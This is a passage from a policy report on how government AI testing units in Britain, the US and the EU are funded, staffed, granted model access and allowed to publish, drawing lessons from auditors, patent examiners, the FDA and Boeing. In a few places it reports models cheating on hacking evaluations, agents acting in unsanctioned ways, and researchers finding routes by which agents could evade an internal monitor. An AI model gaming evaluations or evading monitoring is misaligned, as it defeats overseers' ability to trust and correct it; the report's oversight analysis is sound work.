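Officials also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, who negotiated CAISI's first testing agreements, joined Anthropic the same year she left government. Nothing suggests that she was lenient with the company, but officials who now negotiate with Anthropic know that it has hired one of their predecessors.

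Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, went to work on Anthropic's external affairs. Former ministers and senior officials had to seek advice on such jobs from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). ACOBA considered Sunak's part in creating AISI and found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in the hope of a job. But it saw a risk of "unfair access and influence" and barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic (Bicer, 2026). Sunak said he would give the earnings to charity. ACOBA could publish its disapproval but could not punish anyone. The government closed it in October 2025 and divided its work between two other bodies. For most civil servants, including most of AISI's researchers, their own department decides on such jobs.

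US federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a government matter that affects their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Ethics rules also generally bar new recruits from working on matters involving their former employer for a year. Officials who leave may join a company whose case they handled, but they may never represent anyone else before the government on that case. European Commission staff, including those of the EU AI Office, must report new jobs for two years after they leave, and the Commission can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests.

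### Agreements with the companies

Institutions have conflicts of interest too. The British government tests the products of companies that it also wants as investors and suppliers. In February 2025, DSIT announced a partnership between Anthropic and the government's Sovereign AI unit in the same press release as AISI's new name. The release quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how its assistant Claude could help government agencies and on the company's continued work with AISI. The partnership memorandum named no sum of money and was not legally binding, but in January 2026 DSIT chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the government's website.

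OpenAI signed a similar memorandum in July 2025. It covered possible investment in British data centres, the use of OpenAI's models in public services, and closer technical work with AISI. That month Google's cloud business offered to help train up to 100,000 civil servants. In December Google DeepMind agreed a wider partnership with the government, and AISI signed its own research agreement with the company.

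The main safeguard is that different teams handle the commercial work and the testing. This separation is weak while both teams report to the same ministers and a single document covers both subjects, because a company that disliked a test result could raise it in a meeting about a data centre. There is no public sign that this has happened. AISI's red team was still talking openly in 2026 about breaking OpenAI's safeguards, which suggests that it had not been silenced.

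UK AISI also accepts money from companies, though not for its own tests. Its Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems act as intended. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million, and Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic supplied computing power, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million.

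OpenAI gave $7.5 million of the new money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the amount as £5.6 million, which is about a fifth of the whole fund and nearly half of the February increase. The announcement gives no figure for Microsoft's support. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit organisation, helps to administer OpenAI's grant, so the company does not simply pay researchers of its choice. However, Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, sits on the project's advisory board with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser.

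OpenAI's gift equals about 8% of one year of AISI's budget and is passed on as grants, so AISI could easily do without it. The academics who receive the grants may find that harder, and they are among the few outsiders with the skill to check what AISI and the companies report. The project also creates a self-review problem, because if a developer adopts a technique that the fund paid for, AISI will have to test how well its own investment works.

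### The case for hiring from the companies

Defenders of hiring from frontier companies usually argue that most people who know how to build or break a frontier model learned it there. A unit that refused to hire them would have fewer conflicts of interest but would miss more dangers. Companies that knew more than the unit could also influence its decisions, as TEPCO did with its regulator before the Fukushima disaster.

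I find this reply convincing about recruitment, but it doesn't justify leaving the recruits' conflicts of interest unmanaged. Hogarth kept his knowledge of the industry after selling his shares. A researcher from OpenAI can test Google's models in the first year. People who have never worked for an AI company can also have conflicts, because they may want to work for one next. So the useful question is what changes people's behaviour once they are in the job.

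### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules already included some familiar safeguards. An auditor could serve a plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But hardly anyone checked the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the measurements usually cost, and some auditors had evidently stopped taking them.

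The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
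- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors more, from 35,000 rupees for the worst quarter to 52,500 for the best half.

Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average plant emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties, cut theirs. Capping the extreme readings from a few plants roughly halves that fall.

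Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This is encouraging for units that hire from AI companies, because it suggests that changing incentives can work even when the staff stay the same.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because they introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. The random rechecks probably mattered too, because if an auditor falsified ten readings, the engineers had an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

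Of the measures in the trial, the central fund is the least useful for AISI and CAISI, because the state already pays their staff. But a company that can choose which government sees its model, and for how long, has some of the power of a plant that chooses its own auditor. The trial most clearly supports having a second team repeat a random sample of a unit's tests without warning. The British and American units published joint evaluations in 2024, but they planned them together, so these were not unannounced checks.

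### Patent examiners and their next employers

Officials paid by the state can still be tempted by better jobs elsewhere. American patent examiners are salaried officials with technical degrees, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file patents, where they earn considerably more. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

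Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Later inventors cited these patents 21 to 27% less often, a sign of lower quality, so better applications probably don't explain the extra grants. Examiners also granted 6.2 to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, perhaps to keep other job options open. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners could behave this way without a secret deal, simply to avoid annoying potential employers.

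Research on other professions is more reassuring. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite studies of bank examiners that found no sign of capture, and a study of lawyers at an American financial regulator that found law firms preferred to hire the harsher prosecutors. AI companies might well reward toughness too, because testers who are good at breaking safeguards would be useful on their own security teams.

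The comparison with AI units is close but not exact. A junior patent examiner decides cases nearly alone, whereas teams carry out AISI's evaluations, and a colleague may notice a conclusion that is too lenient. But an AI tester has far fewer possible employers than a patent examiner. Someone who hopes to work for any of four or five companies has reason to please all of them, and comparing how the tester treats each company would then not reveal the leniency.

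Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against reading their results as a case for banning officials from taking jobs at companies they have overseen. A ban could discourage talented people from joining, and the hope of a good job may make patent examiners work harder. The evidence better supports narrower measures, such as taking testers off a company's models as soon as they discuss a job with the company, and having a colleague who doesn't plan to work there review their recent work on those models.

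### Drug companies' fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is an example of a public body funded partly by the industry whose products it judges. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA a fee when they apply for approval, and by 2025 such fees supplied more than 70% of its budget for human drugs. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agency negotiates privately with the industry every five years over how to use the money. The FDA also holds public meetings, but in the latest completed round, 45 of the 54 participants whose links the researchers checked had ties to the industry.

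The fees that drug companies pay the FDA came with review deadlines, and most of the research is about those deadlines. Mary Olson studied 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. A review that was ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious side effects in a drug's first two years and 11% more reported deaths, according to AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. After accounting for review speed, Olson found that the fees themselves made little difference. But *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no link between review time and side effects. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed a study that found more safety problems in drugs approved just before a deadline.

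Faster approval also helps patients waiting for a drug. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that the fee law had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and had led to the loss of at most about 56,000 through drugs that were later withdrawn. On this evidence, the fee system may well have done more good than harm, even if it made some reviews hastier.

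Critics of the fees that drug companies pay the FDA point to individual approvals. Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), a commentary by the law student Danny Finley, cites the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, which the FDA approved against the advice of its expert committee, and Elevidys, a muscular dystrophy drug that an official approved over the objections of the agency's own reviewers. Both approvals departed seriously from the usual standard of proof, but they are weaker evidence that fees influenced the agency, because patients' families also wanted the drugs and no one can say what the FDA would have done without fees.

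AI units can learn more from the deadlines. A company that pays for testing will want it done quickly, and a tester given five days may miss problems that they would find in five weeks, even if nobody softens the conclusions. If governments ever charge developers for evaluations, the FDA's experience suggests that the fee should be compulsory, that the legislature should set its size and purpose, and that the unit should not negotiate with companies over speed. Contributions to the Alignment Project are voluntary, so a company can stop paying at any time.

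A fee would not protect a unit from its own government either. Finley notes that the Trump administration laid off nearly 3,500 FDA employees in 2025 despite the agency's income from industry, and that the FDA must stop collecting fees during federal government shutdowns.

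## How the units get access to models

AISI and CAISI need developers' consent to access their models, so each company decides which version the units see, for how long and on what conditions. If a unit sees too little of a model, it can misjudge it even with no stake in the model's success.

### What a tester needs

Testers first need enough time before release. Suppose they need ten working days on average to find a serious flaw, and are equally likely to find it on each day they search. Their chance of finding it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is 39% for five days and 86% for 20. In the earlier example, where one new model in five was dangerous, the chance that a model is dangerous is 13% if testers raise no alarm in five days, and about 3% if they raise none in 20.

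Testers also need time to check results that look clear. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Testers have to read the records of a test to learn whether the model solved the task or cheated.

Computing power matters because a model may succeed only on some attempts, or only after working for a long time. Mythos completed AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, so a tester who could run only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail. Evaluations that use little computing power may lead developers and policymakers to underestimate models, which would distort decisions about release, according to a testing institute's statement reported by MLex.

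Testers need both a version of the model without safeguards and the version customers will get, so they can see how well the safeguards hold. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers also need to be able to do more than type prompts and read answers. Access to a model's internal workings lets them search for failures more efficiently, and training it further can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Internal documents help testers decide where to look by showing what the developer trained the model on and what worried its staff.

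### How the terms can bias a finding

A developer can submit a version of a model for testing that differs from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation on a public leaderboard where users compare chatbots' answers, and the model took second place. The released version later came 32nd. Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", but the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have given them a clearer explanation. A government unit that tests an early version of a model could also get results that don't apply to the released version, if the developer keeps training the model after the test.

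Confidentiality can also restrict what an evaluator publishes. The non-profit evaluator METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. METR thus learned more about the model but had less freedom to describe it. A developer's right to comment on a draft is easier to defend than a right to approve it, since the developer can catch errors. DeepSeek might have spotted the weak test software in CAISI's 2025 evaluation if it had seen a draft. But comments can also lead a unit to soften the wording of a correct finding, and readers can't tell which happened unless the unit publishes the comments.

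A unit may also go easy on a company because it wants access to the next model. There is some evidence against this in AISI's case. Transformer noted in July 2026 that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none. Companies evidently tolerate some bad news, and may even want it while they can still fix the problem privately. This is weaker evidence of how they would react to a public finding that they should not release a model at all.

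### The voluntary agreements

The American unit signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). When CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, NIST said that evaluators from elsewhere in government could take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts. Neither announcement specified how many days of access CAISI gets, what either side may publish, or how a company can withdraw.

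The May announcement soon went offline. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), a Reuters report, found that by 11 May the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website. The Commerce Department and the White House didn't immediately respond to questions. In June, Hindustan Times quoted unnamed sources as saying that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed the president's executive order on model testing. The agreements seem to have survived, since Transformer's sources said in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models.

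That executive order promised a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before wider release, and promised that this would not become a licensing regime. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the White House asked OpenAI to stagger a release before the process existed, two weeks after issuing an export order against Anthropic. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that in July two unnamed sources told CNBC that the government now approved which organisations received early access. The White House still called participation voluntary, but a company may feel it has little choice after seeing the government take a rival's product off the market.

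The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was complete, but it did not release the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration what standards it used to decide that a model was too risky to release or share. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

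British ministers disclose little more about AISI's access. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers. An MP then asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This policy may protect commercial secrets, but it also means a company could stop sharing its models without the public finding out.

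### Britain loses access and gets it back

The British government was worried about losing access before it happened. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that in August 2026 the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risks. The American export order in June had already temporarily cut foreigners off from Mythos and Fable, although AISI had tested both before their release.

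On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations only. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked Anthropic to exclude AISI, but had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times, though it had said at the launch that it was working with the American government to widen access in America and abroad.

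AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the loss in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and could still test a range of leading models through its "trusted relationships" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

A possible explanation came on 24 September, two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An anonymous British official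 then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The remark is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished with that model first. If the remark was accurate, the policy would also explain the Mythos 5.1 decision, but nobody has confirmed this on the record.

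On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had dropped the request. Trump's spokespeople and the two companies did not immediately respond, according to Reuters' account in the Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Narayan announced that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain access" to models before release. He said a recent summit with King Charles had helped the talks, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

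| 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | AISI does not get Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's director, in a letter to Parliament |
| Reported 24 September | White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | Anonymous American and British sources |
| Reported 11 October | White House drops the request | The Telegraph, without public American confirmation |
| 12 October | AISI is testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | AI minister, in public |

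Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Narayan's announcement came 41 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, and The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not list all the models AISI was testing. The only model it named came from Google, and the reported request did not concern Google. The public therefore still can't tell from the announcement whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

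AISI had also published an account of "unsanctioned" behaviour by agents running on Mythos 5 shortly before Anthropic withheld the next version. Anthropic was probably not punishing AISI for that report, because it excluded every other foreign organisation too. But AISI's staff could not have known how the company would react to the next embarrassing report, and they have reason to wonder because their access is voluntary.

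### The EU's legal powers

The European Commission can legally require access to models sold in the EU. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

| Power | Applies from | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | 2 August 2026 | Require documents, including the developer's own test results |
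| Evaluate a model | 2 August 2026 | Require access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint outside experts |
| Require changes | 2 August 2026 | Order a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model |
| Fine | 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Makers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access or giving misleading information, and does not first have to prove that the model is dangerous. However, it can evaluate a model only to check compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate serious risks at EU level. AISI's broader research into what models can do would not always meet these conditions.

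No fine or compelled evaluation appears to have become public by early December 2026, four months after the Commission's powers began. It is too soon to call the powers unused, since the Commission may start with confidential discussions. The Commission did not yet have them in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Members of the European Parliament complained that Europe was "not at the table", and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing because of the short notice, according to tportal's *Europa opet nije za stolom i zaostaje*. A Commission spokesman could only point to the powers due in August.

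Farrell (2026) argued in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that Britain had the speed and expertise while the EU had the power to enforce. A right to examine models is of little use without staff who can examine them well, and the EU AI Office had still not filled the post of lead scientific adviser that it advertised in late 2024. Its technology specialists worked on yearly contracts for at most six years.

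The Act also applies to models that companies put on the EU market. A developer that offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, may have no duty to show it to the AI Office. The same may be true of models that companies use only internally.

### Boeing and the aviation regulator

A regulator can have strong legal powers and still depend on the company it inspects. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner, but it has never employed enough engineers to check each part itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed these employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing did the work, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

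In 2011 Boeing launched the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new plane had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. At first MCAS was meant only for rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now act repeatedly on a false reading from a single sensor.

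Meanwhile, the FAA was handing over more of the approval work to Boeing. According to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency initially delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes what the FAA did not learn about MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this, but none reported it to the agency. In 2016 a Boeing pilot persuaded FAA officials, who did not know how far Boeing had extended MCAS, to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In a company survey that year, 39% of the authorised employees who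 responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight repeatedly triggered MCAS until the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed after a similar failure on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

A review by aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Official inquiries disagreed about the remedy. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary found that delegation was sound in general and should continue because American aviation had an excellent safety record under it. The failures also went beyond delegation. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might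 suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes fly with new instructions to pilots. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals whom companies choose and banned pressuring them.

AISI's testers do not work for the companies, so they are better placed than Boeing's authorised employees to report bad news. AISI's position is closer to the FAA's when it relies on information that developers produce themselves. Its November letter to the Prime Minister used figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on how much research their models were doing, and Inc. Russia noted that much of this evidence rested on the companies' own assessments. If a company has not described a system fully, AISI may not know which questions to ask, as happened to the FAA with MCAS.

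### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers offered outsiders more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would receive access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

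OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Such access can reveal problems that testing a finished model would miss. In a three-week exercise that METR described in October, one researcher from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research examined how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. They also learned that, when their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says it now monitors all such training for its most capable models.

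Unlike Boeing's authorised employees, these evaluators work for their own organisations, so the developer can't deny them a promotion. But their access is less secure than a bank examiner's, because a bank has to admit its examiners by law, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can decline to renew an agreement. Like AISI, METR also has to protect its relationship with both companies. These arrangements don't give a government unit the same access. If ministers rely on METR's reports, they will depend on a private group that needs the developers' permission.

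### What a legal right of access would change

Several proposals for redesign include compulsory access, which would mainly remove the developer's power to refuse. If the law also set a minimum testing period and required a version without safeguards, a unit would no longer have to bargain over either. Its staff could publish an unwelcome finding without risking access to the developer's next model. Refusals that now surface as newspaper rumours would become offences that someone could investigate.

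A British law would have helped less in September 2026. If the White House did ask Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their models, a British order would have conflicted with an American request, possibly backed by export controls. The companies could also have avoided a British duty tied to sales by not selling in Britain. The threat of losing that market might persuade a company to cooperate, but it is weaker when the company already wants to keep a model in the United States.

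The timing of tests would also remain a problem. AISI warned in its November letter that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A right to test models before release would come too late for dangers that arise inside the company. UK AISI suggested in 2024 that it would be better to test models at intervals throughout development. To do that, a unit would need the right to know that a model exists, which developers currently have little reason to volunteer.

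A company that must hand over its model may volunteer less information. Engineers who now discuss a weakness frankly with AISI might refer its questions to lawyers if the answers could lead to a fine. The FAA could demand almost any document from Boeing, but it did not ask for the 2012 simulator result because it did not know about the test.

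## Who decides what is published

When a tester finds a danger, several other people review the finding before it can be published. The test team decides whether the result is reliable, and the head of the unit approves a report. The developer may see a draft, because it can contain trade secrets or mistakes that only the developer would notice. Officials in the parent department, the security agencies and the national leader's office may then want to influence what is published.

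Neither the British nor the American government appears to have published a list of who must approve a report. The table therefore includes both what the people it lists have done and what their positions would let them do.

| Who | What they could do | What they are known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Ask for changes, or withhold the next model | OpenAI had to approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 |
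| Arvind Raman, CAISI's acting director | Rewrite or hold back a report | Nothing public |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Delay a report or frame it | Gave a political statement that his department put ahead of the detailed DeepSeek findings |
| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | Tell CAISI to stop publishing | Reportedly did so in June 2026, with other officials |
| Joshua Rudd, director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Keep test results classified | Nothing public |
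| Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's directors | Rewrite or hold back a report | Signed AISI's letter of November 2026 |
| Andy Burnham, British prime minister, and his ministers | Delay or stop a report, or release private advice | Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter |

There is no public evidence that anyone in the table changed a government unit's result. The known interventions affected whether a report was published and what readers saw first.

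### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names only one of those officials, Cairncross. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies during the pause, which was to last while agencies carried out a new executive order. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman responded only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

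President Trump had signed the executive order, number 14409, a week earlier. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", which developers may voluntarily submit for review before release. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The section on testing has no provision for informing the public or Congress. It gives the Commerce Department a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and does not mention CAISI.

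Trump's order did not require CAISI to stop publishing. The classified process covers hacking, but CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers and compares models in mathematics and science, so the reported pause went further than the secrecy the president had ordered. NIST still assigns CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. However, the pause did not breach CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

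In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2026, CNAS researcher James Sanders called the classified process unusual. Evaluators often keep their questions secret, but they routinely publish results and methods, including for tests of hacking ability. Sanders thought that classification would give officials more leeway over which models to cover and require much more trust that they were choosing properly. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration had undermined such trust by gutting agencies and listening to outside interests.

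Classification also means that staff who leak a result may go to prison, rather than just lose their jobs as they might for leaking an unclassified draft. The 2009 executive order on classified information forbids officials to classify something to hide an error or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can hardly check whether officials obey, since they can't read what was classified.

### Two letters from Congress

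Members of both parties objected to the pause. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used its reports to compare Chinese models with American ones and to warn businesses about DeepSeek's security flaws. The first argument applies to every model CAISI tests, while the second supports publishing reports on Chinese models in particular.

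In a 13 August letter to Lutnick, Representative Khanna, a Democrat, asked about the pause as well as CAISI's directors (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why officials had blocked CAISI's assessments and removed the May announcement of its testing agreements, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. No reply to either letter appears to be public.

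### What CAISI published before and after

The table lists CAISI's public reports on particular models, since that is the simplest way to find out what the order stopped. It leaves out guidance documents and general research.

| Published | Model | Developer's country | Results on political censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with AISI | United States | No |
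| December 2024 | OpenAI o1, with AISI | United States | No |
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | Yes |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Yes |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | No |
| *9 June 2026* | *The Journal reports the pause* | | |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, with AISI | China | No |

Transformer wrote in July that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and the Associated Press reported much the same in November in a story carried by ABC News. But the table suggests that CAISI could still publish some assessments. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it nine days later (CAISI, 2026). The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed within a week. Either the pause never covered Chinese models, or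 officials made exceptions for them, or they relaxed it after Budd's letter. Outsiders can't tell which without the text of the instruction.

Publication had also become selective long before June. CAISI's last full report on an American model appears to be the one on o1, from the final weeks of the Biden administration. Since then CAISI has tested many American models but published separate assessments only of Chinese ones. In May it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald, so the public has seen a small fraction of its work. CAISI was already not publishing regular reports on American models when the June order came, though the order may have blocked some that were about to appear.

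American models still appear in the reports as points of comparison. The full CAISI report on GLM-5.2 includes scores on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. Whoever cleared the report evidently did not consider an American model's hacking score too dangerous to publish, so it is hard to see why security would rule out a short public report on Mythos itself.

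CAISI seems to have published no assessment of any model between late July and late November. On 24 November the only news item on its home page was still the GLM-5.2 assessment. The Associated Press was therefore right about the autumn. The pause is odd because it was supposed to last only while agencies carried out the president's order, and the White House declared its testing framework complete on 3 August. Officials may think the work is unfinished, or the temporary pause may have become a lasting policy without an announcement.

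### The missing results on censorship

Khanna's letter also cited a press report that CAISI had stopped publishing what it found about censorship in Chinese models. CAISI's reports support this. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7% in English. None of the three later reports has a comparable figure. The one on GLM-5.2 limits its scope to "capabilities, security, and safeguards".

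The June order cannot explain the first omission, because Trump signed the order a month after the V4 Pro report came out. The words "as appropriate" in the AI Action Plan permitted withholding such findings, but not skipping the research.

Neither security nor a wish to protect the reputation of American models explains the missing censorship score well, because the score would not help an attacker and earlier scores had made American models look good. CAISI may have dropped the test because it had few staff and more urgent work. Someone may have wanted to avoid annoying Beijing. CAISI may also have run the test and withheld the results. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, though CAISI could have settled the matter with one sentence in the report.

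### What AISI publishes

AISI publishes more than CAISI but has no firmer right to do so. It was slow to start publishing. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, but an article on the Russian-language site PulseHub noted that it rarely released results or said whether companies had acted on them. Its first published results, in May 2024, showed that the safeguards on the five models tested were easy to break, but identified the models only by colour names, so readers could not tell which companies had made them. AISI named the models in its joint reports with the American unit later that year, and its Mythos report shows that it can now publish in detail.

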